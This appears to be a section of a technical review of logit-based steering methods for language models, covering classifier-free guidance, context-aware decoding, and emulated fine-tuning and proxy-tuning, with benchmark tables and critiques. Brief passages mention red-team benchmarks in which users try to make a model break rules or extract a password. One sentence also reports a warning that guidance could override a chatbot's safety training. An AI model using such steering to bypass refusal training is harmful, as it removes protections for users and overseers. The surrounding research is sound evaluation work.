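
Guidance runs the model twice for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. A user could instead run an unguided model with twice as many parameters for about the same computation. Sanchez and colleagues claim that guidance performs about as well as the larger model, without the expense of training it.

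To test the claim, they plotted each model's accuracy against its computation per token, doubling the computation for guided models. For each benchmark, they fitted one curve to the guided models and another to the unguided ones, then tested whether the curves differed using analysis of covariance (ANCOVA). They found no significant difference on five of the nine benchmarks, at a threshold of 0.01. The guided models did better on LAMBADA and SciQ, and the larger unguided models did better on WinoGrande and TriviaQA.

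This is weaker support than it seems. With only 15 models on each side, a test can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not show that two curves are equal. The strict threshold also makes it easier to find "no difference". HellaSwag and PiQA had p-values of 0.012 and 0.030, so at the more common threshold of 0.05 the curves would have differed significantly on six of the nine benchmarks. The comparison also used each guided model's best guidance strength, an advantage that the unguided models could not have.

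The published scores at a fixed γ of 1.5 allow a more direct comparison. Pythia 2.8B is twice the size of Pythia 1.4B, and LLaMA 65B is about twice the size of LLaMA 30B.

| Accuracy, % | Pythia 1.4B | Same, guided | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 30B | Same, guided | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 61.6 | 72.7 | 64.6 | 77.5 | 83.9 | 79.1 |
| SciQ | 79.4 | 85.1 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 95.1 |
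| ARC, easy | 53.8 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 78.9 | 83.2 | 79.7 |
| ARC, challenge | 28.6 | 29.6 | 33.1 | 52.9 | 57.4 | 55.6 |
| HellaSwag | 52.1 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 82.6 | 85.3 | 84.1 |
| PiQA | 71.1 | 72.5 | 73.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| BoolQ | 63.0 | 63.8 | 64.7 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| WinoGrande | 57.4 | 56.0 | 60.1 | 75.8 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| TriviaQA | 15.9 | 15.9 | 22.1 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| Average | 53.7 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 77.4 | 78.9 | 79.0 |

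On average, guidance achieved about 70% of the benefit of doubling the parameter count for Pythia and nearly all of it for LLaMA. Much of guidance's benefit comes from LAMBADA. Without that benchmark, guidance achieved a little under half of the benefit of doubling for Pythia and a little over half for LLaMA. The two methods also help with different tasks. On TriviaQA, where a model needs to have stored the fact, doubling the parameters added 6.2 points for Pythia and 3.6 for LLaMA, while guidance left the score unchanged or lowered it.

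Memory matters as well as computation. A guided model stores only one set of weights, but it keeps two copies of the cache, the intermediate results that a model saves for every token it has read. Suppose the model's weights take up P bytes and its cache C bytes per token, and a model of twice the size needs 2P and C′. With S tokens in the cache, the guided model needs P + 2CS and the larger one 2P + C′S. The guided model therefore takes less memory as long as

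S < P ÷ (2C − C′)

For LLaMA-7B at the usual precision, P is about 13.5 gigabytes and C is about 0.5 megabytes. For the 13B version, C′ is about 0.8 megabytes. The limit is then roughly 60,000 tokens, or about 30 texts of LLaMA 1's maximum length. A service that generates many texts at once could reach this limit, though a single user would not.

### Reasoning and code

Longer answers give guidance more chances to do harm. Sanchez and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, on arithmetic problems with chain-of-thought prompts. As γ rose slightly above 1, more answers ended in a form the scoring program could read, and accuracy improved. Above γ = 1.5, the answers remained readable but accuracy fell because the reasoning got worse.

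Tests on code show the same rise and fall. HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and pass@k is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table gives results for two CodeGen models at a temperature of 0.2.

| γ | 350M, pass@1 | 350M, pass@100 | 2B, pass@1 | 2B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% | 29.8% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 28.0% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% | 29.2% |
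| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 24.4% |

The largest gains in pass@1 amount to one or two tasks out of 164. The paper's results for a 6-billion-parameter model are identical to those for the 2B model, presumably by mistake, so they add no evidence.

At this temperature, guidance lowered pass@100 at every strength in the table. The guided models never solved some tasks that the unguided models solved occasionally. Guided image generators lose variety in a similar way. At a temperature of 0.8, guidance raised the 2B model's pass@1 by more, from 12.3% to 14.9%, but lowering the temperature to 0.2 raised it to 19.5%. Part of the benefit at high temperatures therefore comes from guidance making sampling less random.

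In Falcon-7B, a base model, guidance reduced the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of their spread, from 5.4 to 4.7. It also changed the order of the most likely tokens, which lowering the temperature cannot do. The instruction-tuned version of Falcon had about the same entropy as the guided base model, but their most likely tokens were mostly different. Stronger guidance therefore doesn't reproduce instruction tuning, even though both make a model's output depend more on its prompt.

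In another test, GPT-J wrote code in the requested programming language 73% of the time without guidance and 86% of the time at γ = 1.25. This is clearer evidence that guidance improves adherence to the prompt than the question-answering benchmarks provide, because those also test knowledge.

The best γ was usually below 2, whereas image generators commonly use 3 to 5. Sanchez and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that removing the prompt may change a text prediction more than an image prediction, and that softmax magnifies changes in the largest logits. Negative prompts worked with higher values. Two prompts that differ in a single word give similar predictions, so the small difference between them can be multiplied by a larger γ.

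### Guiding tokens is not reweighting texts

Like the original derivation for images, the argument for the rule starts from complete outputs. If c is the prompt and w a whole text, guidance is supposed to sample from

guided p(w) ∝ p(w | c)^γ ÷ p(w)^(γ−1)

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so Sanchez and colleagues split the guidance formula into one factor per token and guide each token separately. The split ignores per-token normalisation. At every step, softmax rescales the combined scores to sum to 1, by an amount that depends on the tokens already chosen.

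A two-token text can show the difference. The first token is A or B, with equal probability whether or not the model sees the prompt. The second is x or y, with equal probability if there is no prompt. The prompt raises the probability of x to 0.9 after A but leaves it at 0.5 after B. The table gives the probability of each text, with γ = 2 in the last two columns.

| Text | Without prompt | With prompt | Reweighting whole texts | Guiding each token |
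|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| A y | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| B y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Starting with A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

To reweight whole texts, the program squares each text's prompted probability and divides the result by its unprompted probability. This gives 0.81, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.32. The two texts that start with A contribute 0.82, or 62% of the total.

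Token-by-token guidance doesn't make A more likely, because the predictions with and without the prompt are identical at the first token. The prompt affects only the second token, and by then the choice between A and B is fixed. If the first token is A, guidance raises the probability of x from 0.9 to 0.99.

The missing factor is the sum by which softmax divides at each step:

Z = sum over the vocabulary of prompted^γ ÷ unprompted^(γ−1)

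After A, Z is 0.9² ÷ 0.5 + 0.1² ÷ 0.5 = 1.64, and after B it is 1. Multiplying the equal starting chances by these sums gives 1.64 to 1, which is the 62% for A in the table. For γ above 1, Z is never below 1, and it grows as the prompted and unprompted predictions move apart. Token-by-token guidance therefore penalises texts that pass through points where the prompt makes a large difference, compared with the whole-text formula. This effect accumulates, so if A led to ten such tokens in a row instead of one, the whole-text formula would favour A by 141 to 1, while token-by-token guidance would still choose A half the time.

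Jiang and Ma's correction for image diffusion has the same form. When the two predictions for a token are close, the logarithm of Z is approximately ½γ(γ − 1) times the average squared relative difference between them. For both images and text, guidance works one step at a time and cannot account for how much the condition will matter later. DExperts also applies softmax at every token, and it departs from its formula for whole texts in the same way.

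Sampling methods can correct for this with extra computation. In importance resampling, the program generates many guided texts, gives each a weight equal to the product of its Z values, and picks one with a probability proportional to its weight. Sequential Monte Carlo resamples while the texts are still being generated, regularly copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones. With 100 texts in the example, about 50 would start with A and 50 with B. Their weights are known once the model has predicted the second token, and resampling then leaves about 62 that start with A. Using more texts brings the result closer to the formula, but this does not necessarily make the text better, because a preference of 141 to 1 for one opening would remove most of the remaining variety.

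### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in May 2023, applies the rule more narrowly, to make a model rely more on a document in its prompt. When a user asks a model to summarize a document or answer a question about it, the model may answer from what it learned in training and ignore the document. In context-aware decoding, the anti-expert receives the question but not the document, so subtracting its predictions reduces the influence of what the model learned in training.

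Suppose a document names a company's new chief executive, but the model remembers the old one. The following probabilities are invented.

| Answer | With document | Without document | Guided, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New executive | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Old executive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Anyone else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The document quadruples the probability of the new name, but without guidance the old name is still the most likely answer. Guidance amplifies the change until the new name comes first. It would do the same if the document were wrong. Context-aware decoding makes answers more faithful to the source, which makes them more accurate only if the source is more reliable than the model's memory.

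### System prompts in instruction-tuned models

The early experiments on system prompts used a chatbot that often ignored them. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model that Meta had trained extensively to follow instructions. As the anti-expert, they used the same model given the conversation without its system prompt. They also added a plausibility constraint with the usual cut-off of 0.1, which brought modest further gains.

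They used five tests:

- The handwritten cases are 239 user messages that agree or conflict with realistic system prompts, many of which they adapted from public chatbots.
- The distractors are 504 conversations filled with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation.
- S-RULES gives the model rules for a game or a security task, and users try to make it break them.
- TensorTrust uses attacks from an online game in which players try to extract or bypass a password.
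- S-IFEval puts precise instructions about the form of the answer in the system prompt.

The last two columns are for a version of the model that Mu and colleagues trained further to follow system prompts, first on good examples and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Pass rate, % | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Same, γ = 1.5 | With further training | Same, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
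| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| S-RULES | 62.3 | 63.5 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| S-IFEval | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

With the best γ for each test, scores reach 78.8% on distractors and 77.2% on S-IFEval, and both gains are well outside the margin of error. The large gain on distractors makes sense because the examples of the unrelated task appear on both sides of the subtraction, so much of their influence cancels. The improvements on the other three tests could be due to chance.

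Further training did better than guidance on all five tests, by more than 20 points on S-RULES, and it doesn't require a second pass through the model. After that training, guidance added little or nothing. Mu and colleagues find it surprising that guidance works at all, since models usually perform best on inputs like those in their training, and a conversation without its system prompt is an odd input. They suggest that guidance amplifies a mechanism the model already has for obeying system prompts. That would also explain why guidance helped so little after further training, which may have already strengthened the same mechanism.

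Sanchez and colleagues warn that guidance could help people override a chatbot's safety training by giving a harmful instruction more weight than the model's training to refuse it.

### Other kinds of generator

The rule needs only two predictions of the same kind, so it also works for outputs other than words. *GATS* (Żołna, Cabi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI agents that follow written instructions. The agent predicts its next action with and without the instruction, and γ = 1.5 favours actions that the instruction makes more likely. *Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) includes optional guidance in an experimental text model that predicts a vector first and then converts it into a token. The anti-expert in this model does not receive the text that the model has already committed to.

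Diffusion language models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. Guidance usually compares the model's prediction given the prompt with its prediction when the prompt is masked. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) instead builds a new anti-expert at each step. It masks the tokens about which the model is least confident, predicts again with those tokens hidden, and subtracts the result. The guidance therefore acts mainly on the uncertain parts of the text. Tang and colleagues' method for reasoning models instead hides the tokens about which the model is most confident.

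### Images made of tokens

Like language models, autoregressive image generators predict tokens one after another, with each token standing for a small patch of the image. Most use classifier-free guidance, although text models with the same design write well without it. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to explain this difference in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*.

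Three models, LlamaGen, Lumina-mGPT 2.0 and Emu3, generated images by always picking the highest-scoring token. Using the prompted logits alone gave images that were almost a single colour. Using only the difference between prompted and unprompted logits, which corresponds to an unlimited guidance strength, gave images overloaded with detail. Ordinary guidance, which lies between the two, gave recognisable pictures. Texture measurements on 500 images showed the same pattern for most of the models.

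The plain images arise because the prompted and unprompted predictions mostly agree on their top tokens, and those tokens repeat earlier ones. The guided logits can be written as

unprompted + (1 + α) × (prompted − unprompted)

The preference for repetition is in the first term and keeps its original strength, while the information about texture is in the difference and grows with α. Guidance therefore makes the information about texture strong enough to outweigh the preference for repetition.

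Zhou and colleagues also analysed a simplified model with one attention layer, the component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, and proved that the preference for repetition can persist even when the model is well trained. Photographs contain many patches of nearly uniform colour, such as sky or a wall, so the most likely neighbour of a patch is often a similar patch. Always choosing the most likely token then fills the image with a single colour, although each choice is reasonable by itself. Contrastive decoding reduced a similar kind of repetition in text from GPT-2.

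The proof covers only a very simple model, and the experiments isolate the effect by always taking the top token, whereas generators usually sample. The explanation is therefore better supported for the plain images than for all the improvements guidance makes in practice.

Because the two predictions are so similar, the unprompted pass can also reuse some of the prompted pass's computation. Zhou and colleagues reuse the attention results for the image tokens, which cuts attention computation by about 25% with little loss of quality.

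Guidance is now routine in image generation, both in diffusion models and in generators that predict tokens, but it remains optional in text generation. By 2024, developers had added it to Hugging Face's software library and to llama.cpp, a program for running open models on personal computers. In text generation, it is most useful for a base or lightly tuned model whose output doesn't reflect all of its prompt, and for users who can't train the model further.

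## Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning: moving fine-tuning from a small model to a large one

Two groups worked out at about the same time how to carry the effect of fine-tuning from a small model over to a large one. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, called their method emulated fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues called theirs proxy-tuning. Both use the DExperts rule with α = 1:

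new logits = large base + (small tuned − small base)

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the rule with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives high probability to two cities but doesn't distinguish the correct one from the other. The small base model also gives high probability to the year of his birth. The ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the base model's is therefore higher for places than for years. The large base model favours the correct city over the other, and multiplying its probabilities by this ratio makes the correct city the most likely answer.

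### Fine-tuning as reward maximisation

Mitchell and colleagues derive the rule from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write answers that earn a high score, or reward. Reward alone would let the model drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the base model. The tuned model is then the one that maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

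The KL divergence is the average of log(tuned probability ÷ base probability) over the texts that the tuned model generates. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities differ more. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution:

tuned probability = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

The probabilities here are those of whole answers, and Z is the sum that makes them add up to 1 for a given prompt. Dividing by the base probability and taking logarithms gives

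log(tuned ÷ base) = reward ÷ β − log Z

Since log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, the log ratio ranks the answers exactly as the reward does. The two models' predictions are therefore enough to compute the implicit reward, a reward that would have produced the tuned model. Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on human preferences, uses the same identity to avoid training a separate reward model.

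The last step puts the small models' implicit reward on top of a different base model:

emulated probability ∝ large base × small tuned ÷ small base

The following invented example has three possible answers to one prompt, with β = 1.

| Answer | Reward | Small base | Small tuned | Log ratio | Large base | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
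| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The log ratios are 1 apart, as are the rewards. A large model trained on the same rewards with the same β would have exactly the probabilities in the last column, so in this case the emulation is perfect. B remains more likely than C because the large base model gave B a much higher probability.

The normalising constant Z is a sum over all possible answers, which is infeasible to compute, so both methods normalise at each token instead. This makes the result an approximation even if the implicit reward is right.

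### The assumption that the shift transfers

Much of this derivation is true by definition. Any tuned model is the best solution for the reward log(tuned ÷ base) with β = 1, because putting that reward into the formula returns the tuned model. Mitchell and colleagues use this fact to cover models that learned by imitating good answers, without a defined reward. But the algebra cannot show that a larger model would have the same log ratios after the same training. The method works only if tuning shifts the logits in much the same way at both sizes.

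This can fail in several ways. A large model may learn things from the training data that a small one cannot. It may also already do some of what the small model had to learn, in which case adding the small model's shift changes it too much.

The right strength for the shift is also hard to determine. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that the log ratio is the reward divided by β, so neither number can be worked out from the two models' predictions alone. If the large model's developer would have chosen half the small model's β, the correct α would be 2. Both original papers kept α at 1 in their main experiments, which avoids a search for the best setting but has no special justification.

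Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit reward models generalise worse than models with a dedicated reward output, especially on unfamiliar data, because they rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens. They studied reward models rather than steering, but the result is another reason for caution, since a shift that depends on the small model's exact wording may suit a larger model's wording less well.

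### Emulated fine-tuning on Llama and Falcon

To study what each stage of training contributes, Mitchell and colleagues combined pretraining and fine-tuning from models of different sizes. Up-scaling adds the difference between the small tuned and small base models' log-probabilities to those of the large base model, while down-scaling adds the large models' difference to the small base model. Down-scaling shows what tuning at a large scale adds without large-scale pretraining, but it has no practical use because anyone who can do it already has the large tuned model.

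They tested three families of models, all from 2023:

- Llama 2, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and Meta's chat versions of both.
- Falcon, with 7 and 180 billion parameters, and its chat versions.
- Llama 1, with 7 and 65 billion parameters, and Vicuna, a version tuned on conversations that users had with ChatGPT. The largest Vicuna had only 33 billion parameters, so in this family the large tuned model was smaller than the large base model.

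The models answered 256 prompts from a set of everyday requests to a chatbot and 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 checked the answers for factual errors and scored their helpfulness by estimating the probability that a critical user would be satisfied.

Mitchell and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1. Averaged over model families and datasets, up-scaling reached nearly 0.7 on factuality and improved helpfulness less. Down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality. They conclude that pretraining a larger model mainly adds factual knowledge, while fine-tuning a larger model mainly makes answers more helpful.

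The same experiment also tests the method's assumption that tuning shifts the logits identically at both sizes. If it did, up-scaling would reproduce the large tuned model and score 1 on everything, and down-scaling would reproduce the small tuned model and score 0. Down-scaling improved helpfulness, so the large model's shift contains something useful that the small model's does not.

GPT-4's judgments about facts deserve some caution. To check them, Mitchell and colleagues had people look for errors in 100 answers from a Falcon model that, according to GPT-4, made a mistake about half the time. The human raters agreed with GPT-4 on whether an answer contained an error in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that the human raters were hurried and GPT-4 was usually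 right, though the researchers were checking their own paper's evaluation.

Mitchell and colleagues also tried a milder version of the plausibility constraint, which keeps improbable tokens but sets their multiplier to 1. With a cut-off at the top 95% of the small tuned model's probability, errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289. Stricter cut-offs of 90% and 80% raised errors to about 0.35, and helpfulness hardly changed. Up-scaling works well enough without any constraint, unlike contrastive decoding, which collapsed without one. One likely reason is that up-scaling keeps the target model's prediction at full strength, so the score does not depend on the ratio alone.

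### Speculative decoding

Up-scaling runs three models for every token. Mitchell and colleagues reduced the cost by adapting speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check:

1. The small tuned model writes a block of, for example, eight tokens.
2. The large base model and the small base model each process the whole block in one pass, which gives their logits at every position.
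3. The program computes the combined prediction at each position and picks a token from it.
4. It keeps the block up to the first position where the picked token differs from the draft, and starts a new block from there.

A language model needs eight passes to write eight tokens, but only one to check them. The shortcut therefore runs the large model far less often without changing the final text.

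For Llama 2, the best block size raised the speed from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second on the chatbot requests and from 6.1 to 15.1 on ELI5, nearly 2.5 times as fast. The ordinary 70B chat model ran at 9.3 on ELI5, though it would also run faster with a small model drafting for it. The technique works because the small tuned model and the combination agree on most tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, they differed most on a digit of the calorie count and on one later word. Blocks of 16 tokens were slower than blocks of eight because a longer draft is more likely to contain a disagreement, and the rest of the draft after it is wasted.

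### Proxy-tuning on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tested the same rule on standard benchmarks. They steered the 13B and 70B base versions of Llama 2 with the 7B chat and base versions, using greedy decoding and no worked examples in the prompt. On AlpacaFarm's 805 open-ended instructions, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. On ToxiGen, the models had to continue a list of hateful statements. On TruthfulQA, they answered once by choosing from a list and once in free text. A free-text answer counted only if it was both true and informative.

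| % | 7B chat alone | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, own words | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

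The last column gives the proxy-tuned model's improvement over the base model as a share of the chat model's improvement. Liu and colleagues report an average of 88% for the 70B model (the scores in the table give 87%) and 91% for the 13B model.

Proxy-tuning's results varied widely between benchmarks. It closed only about half of the gap on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, and a result above 100% on TruthfulQA offsets much of that shortfall in the average.

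Measuring from the base model also exaggerates the method's benefit. A base model continues text instead of answering, so it fails at AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen whatever it knows, and any chat model closes most of the gap on those two tests. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap. A user who already has the small chat model wants to know how much the large base model adds. Proxy-tuning went 31% of the way from the 7B chat model to the 70B chat model on GSM8K, 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and 70% on AlpacaFarm. Emulated fine-tuning's figure of nearly 70% for factuality is stricter because it is measured from the small tuned model.

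When the models answered TruthfulQA questions in their own words, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned 70B model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, and slightly fewer were informative (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage its knowledge, while steering leaves it intact. That is possible, but the 7B chat model, which certainly doesn't know more than the 70B chat model, also gave a larger share of answers that were both true and informative (81.3% against 79.6%). Something about Meta's tuning of the larger model may explain part of the difference. The multiple-choice results don't support Liu and colleagues' explanation either, since direct tuning won by nine points.

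On TruthfulQA, the chat expert received a system prompt asking for honest and safe answers, but the two base models did not. The logit difference therefore includes the effect of an instruction, much as in classifier-free guidance, as well as the effect of tuning.

When Liu and colleagues raised α from 0.2 to 2, answers to these questions became steadily more truthful, but informativeness peaked at α = 0.4. They think strong guidance makes the model decline to answer more often.

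### Code and single tasks

Liu and colleagues also tested specialist models as experts. For code, they used CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on large amounts of code. For quiz questions (TriviaQA) and arithmetic (GSM8K), they fine-tuned the 7B model themselves on each benchmark's training questions. The code scores are pass@10, and DS-1000 consists of Python problems from the website Stack Overflow.

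| % | 7B expert alone | 13B steered | 13B directly tuned | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

On code, steering improved on the base models but beat the small expert, CodeLlama-7B, in only one of four cases. Running CodeLlama-7B alone would usually have worked better and used much less compute. Liu and colleagues suspect that the large base model's larger-scale general pretraining adds little to a model already specialised in code.

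Models steered by the quiz and arithmetic specialists always outperformed the specialists themselves, though only barely at 13B on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, the 70B model closed 76% of the gap to direct tuning, compared with 53% when the chat model was the expert. The weak arithmetic result in the main experiment was therefore due partly to the chat model and partly to the method.

The arithmetic experiment also shows that the rule can make a large model use an answer format it was not trained on. The training answers end with four hash symbols followed by the result. More than 99.7% of the steered models' answers ended this way, although the base models would hardly ever use this format.

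### Which tokens change

Proxy-tuning changed the 13B model's most likely next token at between 13.5% of positions (on GSM8K) and 24.6% (on ToxiGen). The changes were most frequent at the start of an answer, but steering only the first few tokens doesn't work well because the base model then tends to repeat itself endlessly.

On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most included "Here", "Additionally", "While", "common" and "provide", typically in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". These words are used to set the tone of an answer, question the premise or decline to reply, and carry little factual information.

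Liu and colleagues compared the two sides of the equations in arithmetic answers. Steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of the equals sign, where the model has to decide what to calculate, and by 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct. They took this as a sign that the small models contribute more to setting up the reasoning than to the facts. The large model may also have been more confident about the results to begin with, which would leave less room for an increase.

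### GPT-3.5 with five probabilities

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on a model with private weights, GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2023 chatbot model. Its training data ended in September 2021, and they wanted to update it with later news. OpenAI's service returned only the five highest log-probabilities and could not continue a partly written answer, so the experiment was limited to answers one token long. They used 3,531 multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023 and adjusted only the scores of the letters A, B, C and D.

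To make the expert, they trained Llama 2 7B further on ten articles per question, found through Google. This raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the resulting change in its predictions to GPT-3.5's predictions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This gain is statistically significant but small, even though the articles were chosen for the test questions. The experiment is more useful for showing that a pair of models far weaker than the target can still improve it.

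### Knowledge from pretraining, style from fine-tuning

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Some of the evidence fits this well. Pretraining at a larger scale improved factuality, tuning mostly changed stylistic words, and a pair of 7B models, one tuned and one untuned, made a 70B base model follow instructions almost as well as the 70B chat model.

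But the results depend on what the model learned in tuning. CodeLlama's further training added programming skill, and the GPT-3.5 experiment transferred facts about recent events, so a logit difference can transfer knowledge too. Tuning a large model also seems to give it something beyond the small model's style, since a gap remained on arithmetic and responses were more helpful when emulated fine-tuning used the large models' logit difference.

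Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the two directly. They trained a Llama 2 base model to imitate its chat version, changing only the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into logits. This training can change the style of the model's answers but not how it processes the text. The trained model became as safe and non-toxic as the chat model, but achieved only 58% of the chat model's improvement in arithmetic and 78% in truthfulness.

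In one example, the restyled model set out the cost of three orders of pastries step by step, as the chat model did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The chat model's tuning had changed the prediction at the first digit of the total, and the output layer alone could not reproduce that change.

The dispute is partly about words. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that critics show performance still rising after much further tuning, while supporters show that a thousand examples or a good prompt is enough. The paper proposes measuring how much information a model needs to reach a given score by the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and it can use the model without adding to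 its length.

For three open models from 2025, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some tasks. Pretrained models could reach high scores, but often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to perform at their best. After further training by their developers, much shorter programs were enough. On this account, pretraining makes the performance possible, and later training reduces the information needed to reach it. Later training therefore changes more than style, but the change may involve little enough information that a small model's logit difference can carry a good part of it.

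### Measuring the shift at several sizes

In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption of a common shift more directly, on models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that other researchers had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They ran 50 answers by the tuned 32B model through the base and tuned models of each size and recorded the difference between the two models' logits at every token. They then compared these differences across sizes using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two differences raise and lower the same tokens in the same proportions. The rule closed more of the gap to direct training when the differences were more similar.

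Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, adding the 14B models' difference to the 32B model closed 84.8% of the gap, and adding the 7B models' difference closed 63.4%. Adding the 7B difference to the 14B model closed 83.9%. The shift therefore transfers well to a model about twice the size and less well to one more than four times the size. It also transfers less well to harder problems. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, the 14B difference raised the 32B model's score from 3.3% to 18.3%, while direct training raised it to 27.6%.

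Only a few pairs of model sizes were available, so they give at most weak evidence of a link between similarity and success. Cosine similarity also ignores the magnitude of a shift, which varies if the models' developers chose different values of β.

### Training the reward, or training on it

Running two extra models to compute one difference is wasteful, and Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, replaced them with one. They train a reward model that outputs a number for each token, and add these numbers to the base model's log-probabilities:

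new logits = base + reward model

The reward model starts as a copy of the base model. For each training example, the program adds the two models' outputs, applies softmax and calculates the usual loss for the correct next token, but it updates only the reward model. Developers can then add the reward model's outputs to those of any base model with the same vocabulary, so that they don't have to repeat the tuning for each newer or larger base model.

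Chijiwa and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, and found accuracy comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning. They also proved that if the new base model's predictions are close to the old one's, the two combined models' predictions are also close, provided that the rewards are not too extreme. This guarantee is of limited use, since people replace a base model because they want different predictions.

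The method failed at code generation with Falcon 3, where a reward model trained with the 1B version lowered the HumanEval scores of the 7B and 10B versions. Training had hardly improved the 1B model's code, so Chijiwa and colleagues think the reward model had learned nothing useful and added noise.

Feng and colleagues use the implicit reward to train the large model rather than to steer it. The large model writes answers, and the program compares how likely each token is under a small model before and after reinforcement learning. Training then makes the large model more likely to choose the tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in the small model. A penalty keeps the large model close to its starting point, and the program adjusts the penalty's weight during training because the scale of the reward is unknown.

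A 1.5B model scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. Training a 7B model to imitate it lowered the 7B model's score from 56.7% to about 50%. When the 7B model instead learned from the log ratio of the small model's predictions after and before reinforcement learning, its score rose to 63.1%. The same signal raised Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%. Subtracting the small model's original predictions thus lets a strong model learn from a weaker one without copying its weaknesses.

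*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) extends the transfer to flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. In a flow model, the log ratio becomes an exact correction to the direction in which the model moves a sample at each step, and the larger model needs no training.

### Running costs compared with ordinary fine-tuning

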